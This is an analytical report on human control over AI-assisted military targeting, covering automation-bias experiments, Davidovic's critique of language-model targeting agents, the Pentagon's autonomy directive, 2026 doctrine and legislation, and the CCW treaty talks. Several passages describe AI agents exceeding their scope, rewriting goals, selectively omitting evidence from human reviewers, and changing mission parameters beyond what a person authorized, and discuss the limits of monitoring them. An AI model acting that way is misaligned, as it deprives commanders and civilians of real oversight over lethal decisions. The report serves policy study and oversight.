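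During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and, in a separate accident, a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen in total. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, describe a cascade of simultaneous human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid. Crews usually defaulted to the automated settings, so overruling the machine would also have meant going against the unit's routine.

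In 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. Teaching crews to distrust the computer might have helped in 2003, but it would have made the 1988 error more likely.

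To measure how people use advice from AI, Horowitz and Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft recognition task. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. A human analyst or an AI system then usually offered a second opinion, and participants could change their answer. After AI advice, those with the least background in AI changed their answer about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Willingness to listen to AI seems to rise with a little knowledge of it and fall with a lot. The advice was right or wrong at random, so changing an answer was not always a mistake.

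Kahn and colleagues repeated the task in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They estimate that, in rounds where participants could check the AI's advice against the picture, cadets followed wrong advice 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the civilians.

Military training may explain the difference, but the civilians had answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Both groups failed to follow correct advice in about 45% of all AI trials. That figure probably overstates their distrust because, judging by the number of trials, it includes people who were already right and had no need to change their answer. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, where people fail to act because the system gave no warning. If the officials who spoke to Bloomberg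 are right, staff who expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence before the Minab strike made this kind of error.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), the most realistic experiment, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of an AI targeting system and found no sign that they approved strikes automatically. They showed algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) describes what appears to be the same experiment, which he ran with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. He reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from AI, but that more detailed information removed the difference.

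Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limits. A lower approval rate also does not prove better judgment, because participants may have rejected sound recommendations along with bad ones. One reader of Schneier's blog wondered whether the participants behaved differently because they knew researchers were studying them. An officer with thousands of names to review might be much less careful.

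Studies differ on whether AI input changes people's decisions. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two simulations in which participants reversed their identifications of enemies and civilians when a robot disagreed with them, even though it disagreed at random. The Australian Army Research Centre reports experiments in which AI input made no detectable difference to people's decisions, seemingly because they were confident in what they had seen for themselves.

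*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether advice changes moral judgements. After three months of working with a robot or human adviser, 62 US military cadets had to weigh the lives of soldiers against those of civilians in a fictional war. When the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, even though more civilians would die, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. Of these 30 cadets, 28 changed their answer again after the adviser recommended the opposite. No group answered again without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds anyway. Still, if an officer's view of acceptable civilian deaths depends on the last recommendation, the officer's approval is a weak check on the system that makes it.

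Few of these experiments used a language model, and overreliance on language models is harder to measure. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) cites their conversational style and complex written output as reasons. An aircraft recognition aid gives one answer, which is right or wrong, whereas a language model can write a page with nine correct statements and one false one, then defend the false one when an officer asks about it.

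In *Confirmation bias* (2025), a non-military experiment, people who discussed questions with a language model were not measurably more accurate than the model alone. They moved less towards its answer when it was wrong than when it was right, so they were not simply copying it. Participants who also saw the model's arguments for both possible answers were more accurate when its own answer was wrong, although this analysis was exploratory. A targeting agent could present the best arguments that a building is a school and that it is a barracks, but the officer would need time to read both.

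Armed forces could test how well their reviewers catch errors by planting some in exercises. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), researchers had a model give a false ranking of survival equipment and defend it with convincing but untrue reasons, then checked whether participants' final answers repeated the error. Planted errors would have to be rare to be realistic. According to a research review cited by Kahn and colleagues, people make more automation-bias errors with a system that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. As a system improves, its reviewers may therefore become less careful and miss a larger share of the remaining errors.

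### Authority to refuse and a way to stop

An officer who spots an error also needs the freedom to act on it. A former senior military official told Defense One (2026) that pressure to find more targets grows as a war continues, because armed forces exhaust their prepared list of targets in about two weeks and then demand more. Under that pressure, rejecting nominations slows everyone down, which gives officers a reason to approve them even if the rules call for independent judgment. Defense One found little evidence that the Pentagon was taking steps to keep users of AI tools sharp, or even to monitor the tools' effects.

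A unit that approves 99 of every 100 nominations may have excellent software or inattentive officers. Planting errors among the nominations would help to distinguish the two. Commanders could also require a reason for both approvals and refusals, so that refusing is not the only choice that creates extra work.

Human review can fail to prevent some harm even if every officer judges every case correctly. The laws of war permit attacks on lawful targets but do not require them, as Shereshevsky points out, and armies have often spared such targets because they lacked the capacity to attack them all. In his illustration, human analysts find 100 legitimate targets in a year and an AI system finds 50 in a day. Each strike might be lawful, but 18,250 strikes a year would destroy far more than 100, and an officer who sees one file at a time cannot correct that total. Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany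 discuss stricter rules for strikes prepared with such software, such as presuming a strike illegal if expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold. Shereshevsky calls this argument theoretical and says he does not know whether armies without the software would destroy much less.

Stopping a weapon in flight is harder than refusing a nomination. In the earlier example of forty drones and three operators, each operator watches 13 or 14 drones. If each check takes ten seconds, more than two minutes pass before the operator sees the same drone again. At 15 metres per second, the drone flies about 2 kilometres in that time. Software can direct the operator to the drone that needs attention, but then the operator depends on the software to detect the problem.

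The default setting determines what a drone does when its operator is distracted. If the drone attacks unless somebody objects, looking away has the same effect as agreeing. If it waits for approval, a distracted operator lets the target escape, and people may also die if the target is about to fire.

### Davidovic's case against nominal approval

Davidovic argues that language-model agents make human judgment ineffective in the parts of the targeting cycle where the agents operate, and that more time and better training would not solve this. Her argument concerns agents that combine intelligence and manage battles in lethal operations. She accepts that some other military agents may be compatible with human control.

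She bases this on four features that make the agents useful: they take initiative in gathering evidence, interpret reports and orders, plan toward goals, and have a dynamic memory of past events. She thinks these features also transfer "normative and epistemic authority" to the agent, meaning the right and power to make morally important choices and the right and duty to form the beliefs behind them.

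She next proposes a minimum standard, which is that human judgment must be a key part of the ordinary explanation of why an attack happened. If a missile hit one building and not the one beside it mainly because an agent collected certain reports, connected them and left others out, the officer's approval was necessary for the strike but explains little about the choice of building.

One of the three objections Davidovic answers is that people already exercise judgment when they design and test the agent. She agrees that people need not decide at every step, but thinks an agent that rewrites its goals and learns from experience can end up doing things that neither its developers' nor its commander's intentions explain.

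Another objection is that people could monitor the agent as it works. Davidovic replies that the volume of processing makes this impossible without a second AI system, which would also have to interpret what it monitors. The human would then be judging whether the agents were working as expected, not whether a building was a barracks. She leaves open whether that kind of supervision would be enough.

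The last objection is that a human still makes the final decision about the target. Davidovic compares this human to a prosecutor. A police officer tells the prosecutor that the suspect was near the scene and owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves the suspect was elsewhere. The prosecutor then decides to charge an innocent person, but the officer's omission is the main explanation for the mistake.

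The comparison fits Minab well, even though nobody has shown that an AI agent chose the facts there. But a prosecutor can ask for the rest of the police file, and an officer has some of the same power if they can open the original pictures, see which reports the agent discarded and send a drone for another look. Human staffs also select what commanders see, and few people conclude that this makes a commander's judgment ineffectual. Davidovic could reply that a commander can question staff officers and knows how they usually work. Her argument is stronger for an agent that sifts thousands of reports in seconds than for one that summarises a dozen documents an officer has time to read.

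Davidovic is mainly concerned with what happens before a recommendation reaches the supervisor. The experiments on automation bias do not settle the matter, because they tested how people respond to a recommendation in front of them. Even a sceptical officer may approve a strike if everything in the file supports it.

Davidovic considers a ban on such agents unrealistic. She wants policymakers to stop relying on human judgment as the central safeguard where it cannot work, because a nominal sign-off is "window dressing" that distracts from other measures. She calls for new testing methods and limits built into the agent's software that don't depend on a language model to interpret them. If policymakers keep human judgment as a safeguard, she wants them to limit how far removed that judgment can be from the outcome.

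### Meaningful human control and the responsibility gap

A broader definition of control would include the designers as well as the officer at the screen. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for such control, tracking and tracing, in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018).

Tracking means the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that matter for those reasons. If a school bus stops beside a rocket launcher, a weapon that meets this condition holds fire. A landmine fails the condition because it reacts the same way to a soldier and a child. Tracing means at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and recognises their moral responsibility for its effects. An officer who activates a weapon without knowing when it tends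 to fail does not meet this condition, although an engineer or a more senior commander might.

Under this definition, human approval of every attack is neither necessary nor sufficient for meaningful control. A language-model agent might do better than an image classifier on tracking, since it may recognize a white shirt on a stick as a sign of surrender. It is likely to do worse on tracing, because even its developers cannot reliably predict how it will interpret an order. The definition does not settle how reliably a system must respond to moral reasons.

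*Meaningful human command* (2023) calls the term "meaningful human control" contentious and suggests approaching it through command. It proposes "advance control directives", which people would write before deploying an autonomous system, partly to make clear who is responsible for it. Such a directive could cover a launcher in an empty valley quite well. It would be less useful for the three tanks in the wood, because its writers would have had to anticipate them.

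If nobody meets the tracing condition, there may be nobody to blame for an unlawful killing. This problem is called the responsibility gap. In *Killer Robots* (2007), Sparrow argues that neither the people involved nor the machine can fairly be blamed. The programmers, for example, may have warned about the weapon's limits. He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act on their own but are not fully responsible for what they do. He concludes that using these weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it.

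In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), Johannes Himmelreich rejects the assumption that commanders have no control over whether autonomous weapons cause harm. A commander who sends an unpredictable weapon into a crowded town chose the weapon and the town, though not the victims. This objection works well for reckless commanders, but less well for a careful one whose thoroughly tested weapon fails in a way nobody expected.

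Simpson and Müller think the crucial question is whether the weapons distribute risk fairly, not whether somebody is to blame for each death. Similarly, people accept that bridges occasionally collapse even though every engineer followed the standards. Simpson and Müller hold that governments have a duty to regulate how companies design and make these weapons. But people who cross a bridge also benefit from it, while civilians near a target usually get only the risk, so a fair distribution would be harder to achieve in war.

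Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how the human operator of an automated system can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. An officer who had 86 seconds and a misleading file would be in this position, because the officer's name is on the approval.

Investigators could avoid this mistake only if they could reconstruct the decision. An article in JUSTICE, a legal journal, defends the Israeli army's procedures but concedes that investigations may suffer when an AI system cannot explain its decisions comprehensibly. A language model can always write an explanation, but the explanation may not describe what produced its recommendation. Investigators would also need a log, outside the agent's control, of which reports the agent used and discarded, what the officer saw, and how long the officer had to look at it.

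## What national rules require of human control

An officer gets the evidence, time and authority to correct a machine only if the armed forces are ordered to provide them. No treaty specifically requires this for autonomous weapons. The latest talks, in Geneva in November 2026, ended with a plan to spend two more years on proposals that could be optional, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). Apart from the general law of war, the rules that apply today are national.

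The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons is probably the most detailed set of rules on the subject that any government has published. It does not require a human in the loop or ban autonomous weapons, although many people, including some American officials, believe that it does.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive's glossary defines "operator" and "failure", but not this phrase. In a 2016 statement cited by Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations described the vagueness as deliberate, because the right level of judgment changes with the environment. A person has no time to approve each shot when a ship's gun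 has a few seconds to stop a missile, but may have plenty when a drone is flying over a town. The phrase can cover both cases, but outsiders cannot use it to tell when a weapon falls short.

The surrounding paragraphs set more specific requirements. A weapon must complete its attack within a period and area consistent with what its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator. For example, a drone sent to search a wood for 20 minutes may not move on to the next village on its own when the time is up. Trained operators must also be able to understand the weapon's controls, see its status, and switch its functions on and off.

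These rules allow a commander to exercise judgment before launch by choosing the weapon, the area and the time limit. They do not require a person to approve each target. The standard applies to what the weapon's design makes possible, so a weapon can meet it even if a particular officer approves everything without looking. However, the armed services must certify that they have trained operators to exercise judgment.

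The directive requires designers, where appropriate, to use technologies and data sources that the relevant personnel can understand, audit and explain. Language models meet this requirement poorly. Engineers can log every tool an agent calls, which helps with auditing, but nobody can yet fully explain why a large model chose one interpretation of an order over another. The directive lets officials decide how much explanation is enough.

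### Who signs, and when

Most autonomous weapons need two rounds of approval from senior officials, one before formal development and one before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment must also approve fielding.

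In the first round, the officials check, among other things, that the design takes account of risks to people and objects other than the target, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. Before fielding, they check what the finished weapon and its operators have demonstrated, whether the legal review is complete, and whether someone will watch for changes in the weapon's data, use and surroundings that could make it fail.

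The definitions of the two stages allow some work to proceed without approval. "Fielding" means operational use, so a weapon can take part in tests, exercises and experiments without the second approval. Formal development starts only after an early design review or, for the largest programmes, a set milestone. A company that writes an orchestrator with its own money might finish it before the Pentagon reaches that point, so officials would first see the design when it was already expensive to change.

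Officials must also review an approved weapon again if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, target sets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from what they approved. The directive does not settle whether this applies when a contractor replaces the language model in an orchestrator with the developer's next version. The drones, the mission and the screens stay the same, but almost every number inside the model is different. Replacing the model probably should count as a substantial difference, because successive models from one developer can differ sharply in how often they exceed their scope, as OpenAI's did.

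### Exemptions and waivers

Semi-autonomous weapons need senior review only if they are also intended to have an autonomous mode. Operator-supervised weapons are exempt if they defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, or if they defend uncrewed vehicles that are already deployed. In both cases they may select only equipment ("materiel") as targets. A gun at an air base could therefore shoot down incoming drones on its own without senior review, but the exemption would not let it select attacking soldiers. The last exemption covers non-lethal weapons, such as jammers, that use no physical force and act only on equipment.

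All these weapons still need ordinary approval, testing and legal review. Cyber tools and unarmed vehicles fall outside the directive entirely.

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four reviewing officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The directive does not define urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts. The waiver does not cover the legal review, which a separate paragraph requires. In a war with as much jamming as the one in Ukraine, a commander could claim urgent need at almost any time. Senior officials might then skip the review for the weapons about to face the least familiar conditions.

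### Why it is neither a ban nor a human in the loop

Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the directive's 2023 revision, told reporters at the time that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. But in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official said the department maintains in the directive that a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities".

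The directive does not require a human to approve every attack, and the phrase "in the loop" does not appear in it. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that attacks without further intervention by an operator. Its review process exists so that officials can approve such weapons, and would have no purpose if a human had to approve each attack.

The official may have been describing current practice. Just Security reads the directive as meaning that the US military does not currently authorise any offensive fully autonomous weapon, and knows of no report to the contrary. But it also found no direct Pentagon statement that such weapons are not in use. The directive only weakly supports this reading, because it allows offensive autonomous weapons after approval and does not require the Pentagon to announce approvals. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an inadequate response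 to the risks of autonomous weapons and found that it did not radically change the 2012 policy.

### Three orders for the same drones

The directive would treat a language-model agent differently depending mainly on what the agent is ordered to do. Suppose an agent is connected to four armed drones, and enemy rocket launchers are somewhere nearby.

| Order to the agent | Category under the 2023 text | Senior review | What remains unclear |
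|---|---|---|---|
| "List possible launchers for an officer to approve" | Agent: not a weapon system. Drones: semi-autonomous | No | Whether the agent is part of the drones' weapon system |
| "Destroy the launcher marked on this picture" | Semi-autonomous | No, unless somebody intends an autonomous mode | How certain the agent must be that it has found the same launcher again |
| "Destroy any launcher in this valley until 14:40" | Autonomous | Yes, before development and again before fielding | Whether choosing the valley, the target type and the deadline is enough human judgment |

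The directive's rules on understandable controls and informed decisions apply to weapon systems, so they don't cover a separate agent that only lists launchers. This is a large gap, because the error at Minab was in the target record, not the missile.

The answer changes if the agent is part of the weapon system. The directive uses the Pentagon dictionary's definition of "weapon system", which includes the related equipment, people and services that a weapon needs to be self-sufficient. If the drones cannot carry out a mission without the agent, the agent is arguably part of the weapon system, and the rules on the system's controls apply.

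The operator who marked the launcher selected an individual target, so the agent can choose the drone, the route and the moment of impact without making the weapon autonomous. But if the launcher drives behind a hill, the agent has to decide whether the vehicle that emerges is the same one. For homing missiles, the directive accepts tactics that "maximize the probability" that the seeker detects only the selected target when it switches on. It sets no minimum probability, and it has no equivalent rule for an agent that may search for half an hour.

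A weapon avoids senior review if it has no mode in which it is "intended to function as an autonomous weapon system". Engineers have to build such a mode into a missile, but the user of a language-model orchestrator may only have to type a different sentence to enable one. The Pentagon could therefore field an orchestrator intended for marked targets without senior review, even though the software would also accept the order about the valley.

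Commanders would need specific approval to switch a unit's Altius drones from semi-autonomous to autonomous use, so the unit could not do this just by changing its procedure. But a tired operator may still break a written rule. Ordinary code that rejects any order without a marked target would be more reliable.

The order about the valley makes the weapon autonomous because it names a general class of target. The weapon is still autonomous if an operator watches by video and can call it off, since the exemptions for supervised weapons cover only defence. The officials could still approve it, but they would have to decide whether the commander's choice of valley, target type and deadline was an appropriate level of judgment, and the directive contains no test for this. It might be if everyone has left the valley. But if refugees are moving through in lorries, the commander would have approved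 attacks without knowing who would be near each launcher.

The officials would also need to know which types of target they were approving, because a language model will accept almost any noun as a target description. They could approve a short list of target types and require a separate program to reject all others.

### The changes of 2026

In April 2026, the Pentagon approved but did not publish a new version of its targeting doctrine, which describes how staffs should choose and attack targets. Bloomberg reviewed the document, and NDTV carried its report. A new chapter on the future predicts a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and the progress of rivals "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

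The doctrine also warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight, and it keeps commanders responsible for following the law of war. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions that use AI, but does not supply them.

When Bloomberg asked about the document, a Pentagon official replied that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. Taken literally, the reply is compatible with the doctrine, because the official was describing current practice and the chapter is about the future. The doctrine also does not authorise any weapon, so a system that let AI initiate attacks would still need senior review under the directive.

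However, the official promised less than it seems. Approving a strike presumably counts as "critical", which the official did not define, but ranking possible targets might not, even when the staff has time to examine only the top few. The promise also cannot cover every automatic weapon, because a ship's gun in automatic mode selects and strikes targets. The official may have meant only newer AI systems, or only attacks on people and places ashore.

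On June 5, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The update must ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. The memorandum does not mention human judgment over the use of force, but it requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A system would meet that definition if a person monitored it and could intervene, even if no one approved its attacks in advance.

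The 90 days ended on September 3. The Pentagon had not released an update by late September, and no news of a release had emerged by December 4. As far as is publicly known, the 2023 text is still in force, but a new version could exist unannounced, as the April doctrine did for two months.

On September 30, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new command for autonomous warfare under a four-star officer, as reported in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The Pentagon plans to establish it by next October, according to a December 3 memo described in Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

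The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's tenets for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The division that helps teach staff about these tenets had filled three of its ten authorised posts.

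It is worrying that three project officials could not say whether their projects would have a monitoring scheme, because the directive requires one before the Pentagon fields an autonomous weapon that needs senior review. The answers do not prove that anyone broke the directive, since the tenets come from a memo and are not binding. Ten projects are also a small sample, and some were at an early stage.

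### What Congress has made law

The directive binds the Pentagon's staff, and a defense secretary can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. A law of December 2023 requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of changing the directive, so they should learn of an update even if the public does not. Another law requires annual reports on approvals and deployments of lethal autonomous weapons. No US statute yet requires human judgment in every use of such a weapon.

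The U.S. Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill would make "appropriate levels of human judgment" a legal duty and put the senior review process into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) lists requirements for autonomous weapons, including supervision by human operators, a way to intervene or end an attack, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would also have to keep a register of failures and near misses. The bill would forbid using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

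These conditions would go further than the directive. If every weapon had to allow supervision and intervention, a drone that hunts for targets after losing its radio link would seem to be illegal, unless the final text made an exception. Jamming has made such drones attractive. The required records would help investigators reconstruct a wrongful strike if somebody recovered them from the wreck or the drone transmitted them first. NOTUS notes that the bill does not specify what an appropriate level of judgment would be in practice.

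The House version mostly instructs the Pentagon to update its own policy. The House passed it by 216 votes to 212 in July, but the Senate's bill stalled after a procedural vote failed. In mid-November, committee staff were negotiating a compromise, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). If Congress does not pass a final bill by January 3, 2027, both bills expire. Democrats would then write the next bill, and Jack Reed, whose proposal supplied much of the Senate text, is in line to chair the Senate committee.

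Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that any policy on this technology could be out of date within six months. This is a reasonable objection to writing technical details into a statute, but a weaker objection to including the principle of human control. Horowitz is less worried about the Pentagon's update, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He still thinks Congress could make a difference by writing into law that human decisions are central to the use of force.

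### The duty to review new weapons

Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol, which binds most countries, requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit, in some or all circumstances, the use of any new weapon, means or method of warfare that they study, develop, acquire or adopt. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but Pentagon policy requires legal reviews anyway, and the directive extends them to modifications of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

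A lawyer who reviews a rifle can leave the job of distinguishing military targets from civilian ones to the soldier who will aim it. If a drone selects its own targets, the lawyer has to ask whether the drone can tell, for example, a missile launcher from a lorry in the places where the armed force expects to use it. The drone may be able to distinguish targets over open sea but not in a town, in which case the lawyer can approve it on the condition that it is used only over open sea. The review would therefore have to rely on test results, especially for a language model that may respond differently to the same input each time.

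The article does not require governments to publish their reviews, no outside body checks them, and only a minority of states are known to have a formal procedure. It also does not specify whether an agent that only nominates targets is a "means or method of warfare", so a government could call the agent office software and skip the review. That would be hard to justify if the agent's list largely determines which buildings an air force attacks.

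Legal reviews may also become faster. A Pentagon memorandum on weapons that shoot down or disable drones calls for legal reviews generally within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Officials must give written reasons when they deny a request to use such a weapon, and requesters can escalate after 30 days without a decision. Ten days may be enough to review a jammer similar to one that lawyers have already approved, but if the Pentagon applied the same deadline to a new attack drone with a language model, the lawyers would have little time to question the test results.

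### Europe, Britain, China and Ukraine

The European Union's AI Act excludes AI systems that developers sell or governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A company that offers a general-purpose model to the European public still has duties under the act, but an army's use of a military version to select targets remains a matter for each member state and for international law.

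British policy resembles the American one. In a 2022 policy paper, the Ministry of Defence called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That involvement could be real-time supervision or limits that people set beforehand on how the weapon operates. Britain could therefore accept the order about the valley in some circumstances, as the United States could.

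A 2017 British military manual reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that can understand "higher-level intent and direction". By that definition, the Harpy is only automated, because it attacks radar transmitters without understanding what its commander wants to achieve. A language-model agent that turns "find the white van near the bridge" into a plan comes much closer to being autonomous, although people would disagree about whether it understands the order.

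In a 2022 paper for the United Nations talks, China called for a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and listed five features: they are lethal, they act without human control for the entire mission, nobody can stop them after launch, they kill indiscriminately, and they learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five, the ban would cover almost nothing, since adding an off switch would exempt a weapon. China described weapons as acceptable if they remain under human control and people can suspend them at any time. Many language-model orchestrators would be acceptable under this description as long as their radio link worked. However, the paper is a negotiating position, and China has no known published rules for its own officers comparable to the American directive.

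Ukraine's ban on fully autonomous operation is the strictest of these countries' rules, at least as UNITED24 Media described it. Ukraine also has the strongest reason to relax its rule, because Russian jamming cuts the radio link a person would use to verify the target.

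## The international negotiations on autonomous weapons

Ukraine's ban and the American directive apply to much the same kinds of drone, and neither binds any other country. Governments have been discussing common rules in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In September 2026 they agreed on a list of possible elements for a future agreement, but in November they failed to agree to negotiate a treaty.

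### How one country can block the rest

The convention is a short treaty from 1980 with general provisions and five attached protocols, most of which deal with a type of weapon, such as mines or incendiary weapons. Its 128 member states can add protocols, and each state chooses which ones to join. They decide by consensus, so a single member, such as Russia, can block a text.

In 1995, the convention's members agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people, before armies had used them widely. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, says the convention has produced no new laws regulating weapons in 30 years. A 2003 protocol is a partial exception, but it mainly concerns clearing unexploded munitions after a war.

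There is a practical reason to require consensus, because a ban may change little if the countries that make the weapons stay out of it. But consensus also lets the most reluctant country determine how strong a text can be.

Talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) were informal until a Group of Governmental Experts took them over in 2017. The group could not agree on conclusions in 2021 (Digital Watch, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*). In 2023, the convention's members asked it to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The group then met formally for 30 days over three years. At its second session in 2024, its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, introduced a draft called the rolling text, which guided the rest of the work. The UN General Assembly, which can pass resolutions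 by majority but cannot make them binding, backed more work on the subject by 152 votes to 4 in 2023 and 166 to 3 in 2024, when Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against (CIVICUS Lens, *Killer robots*). By September 2025, 42 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft (Reaching Critical Will, *CCW Report*). A year later, 76 states supported negotiations, including 70 of the convention's 128 members (Human Rights Watch, *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing*, 2026). The group officially adopted its report on September 4, 2026, though the meeting ran into the early hours of September 5.

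### What the September report contains

The December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. By the following September, "can" had become "is capable of". Hours before the report's adoption, the chair stated for the record that these words apply to the whole definition, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations. What a system's makers designed it for does not matter under the definition, and the group had considered and rejected definitions based on purpose.

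The chair's reading goes further than the American directive, under which the need for senior review can depend on what a weapon's builders intended. On the chair's reading, an orchestrator and its drones would seem to count as autonomous if they could carry out an order to destroy any launcher in a valley, even if the orchestrator was intended only for marked targets. The word "combination" also makes it harder to argue that an agent on a headquarters server is separate from the drones it assigns targets to. But an agent that only gives an officer a list of targets would probably still fall outside the definition.

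The chair also explained that a "specific group of targets" means a group determined by the people planning or carrying out the attack, such as a particular formation. If people name only a class of target and the system decides which objects to attack, the weapon remains within the definition. The Pentagon makes a similar distinction, but neither it nor the chair settles whether the scattered tanks still count as a "group" once they have driven off in different directions.

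Most of the prohibitions in the December draft repeat existing law by banning weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, and attacks on civilians. The most useful one for assessing language-model agents forbids using an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. This rule concerns what the weapon may hit rather than how the model reasons. An agent told to "stop the armoured advance" in a district full of farms might violate it, but might comply if ordinary code confined it to an empty valley until 14:40. According to Human Rights Watch, the adopted report kept restrictions on systems that cannot comply with the law.

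The draft also contained a paragraph directing states not to manufacture, acquire, stockpile or transfer such systems, with narrow exceptions for training and countermeasures. The chair removed it the day before the report's adoption. He explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing duties, as recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Austria and Brazil regretted the decision.

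The draft required "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over all other autonomous weapons, sufficient to ensure that their use and effects comply with the law. It suggested that states limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements. It also called for weapons that can be deactivated in time or can destroy or disable themselves, and that cannot significantly change their mission parameters without human involvement.

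The rule on mission parameters would be hard for a language-model agent to follow. Choosing a different route to the bridge probably does not change a parameter. But Davidovic's imagined agent notes how tree shade alters a vehicle's colour and then accepts a less certain match, which arguably changes the most important parameter. In September, the chair preferred "material" for such changes because he thought "substantially" was ambiguous, although "material" is not much clearer. Türkiye recorded its view that the relevant paragraph still allows autonomous functions within parameters a human has authorised beforehand.

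The adopted report still requires control and human judgment, as the chair told delegates a week later in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. It does not appear to require a person to approve each attack. Türkiye insisted that the wording should not be read as requiring constant direct human control, so a commander could presumably exercise the judgment before launch, as under American and British policy. The report also covers testing, legal reviews and accountability, but it is not legally binding.

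### What negotiators removed

The Washington Post, summarised by IANS, reported that American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text on the last day. Each delegation had about ten legal experts, nearly double the number many other countries brought. The discussion took place after the UN switched off its cameras and observers left. The Post relied on three unnamed people and documents it reviewed, but Human Rights Watch also named Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening the text.

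The December draft did not contain the words "predictability", "reliability", "explainability" or "traceability". Negotiators had added them by July, when all four appeared in one paragraph, according to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). Removing them therefore returned the text to where it had been nine months earlier. The references to ethical considerations and to design and development were older.

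The table shows what each change would mean for a weapon run by a language-model agent if states later turned the report into binding rules without restoring what they had cut. Existing law would still apply.

| Removed or narrowed | Consequence for a weapon run by a language-model agent |
|---|---|
| Predictability | An army would not have to show how much the agent's choice of targets varies when it receives the same order repeatedly |
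| Reliability | An army would not have to show that the agent finds the right targets often enough |
| Explainability | An army could use the agent even if nobody can explain why it interpreted an order one way and not another |
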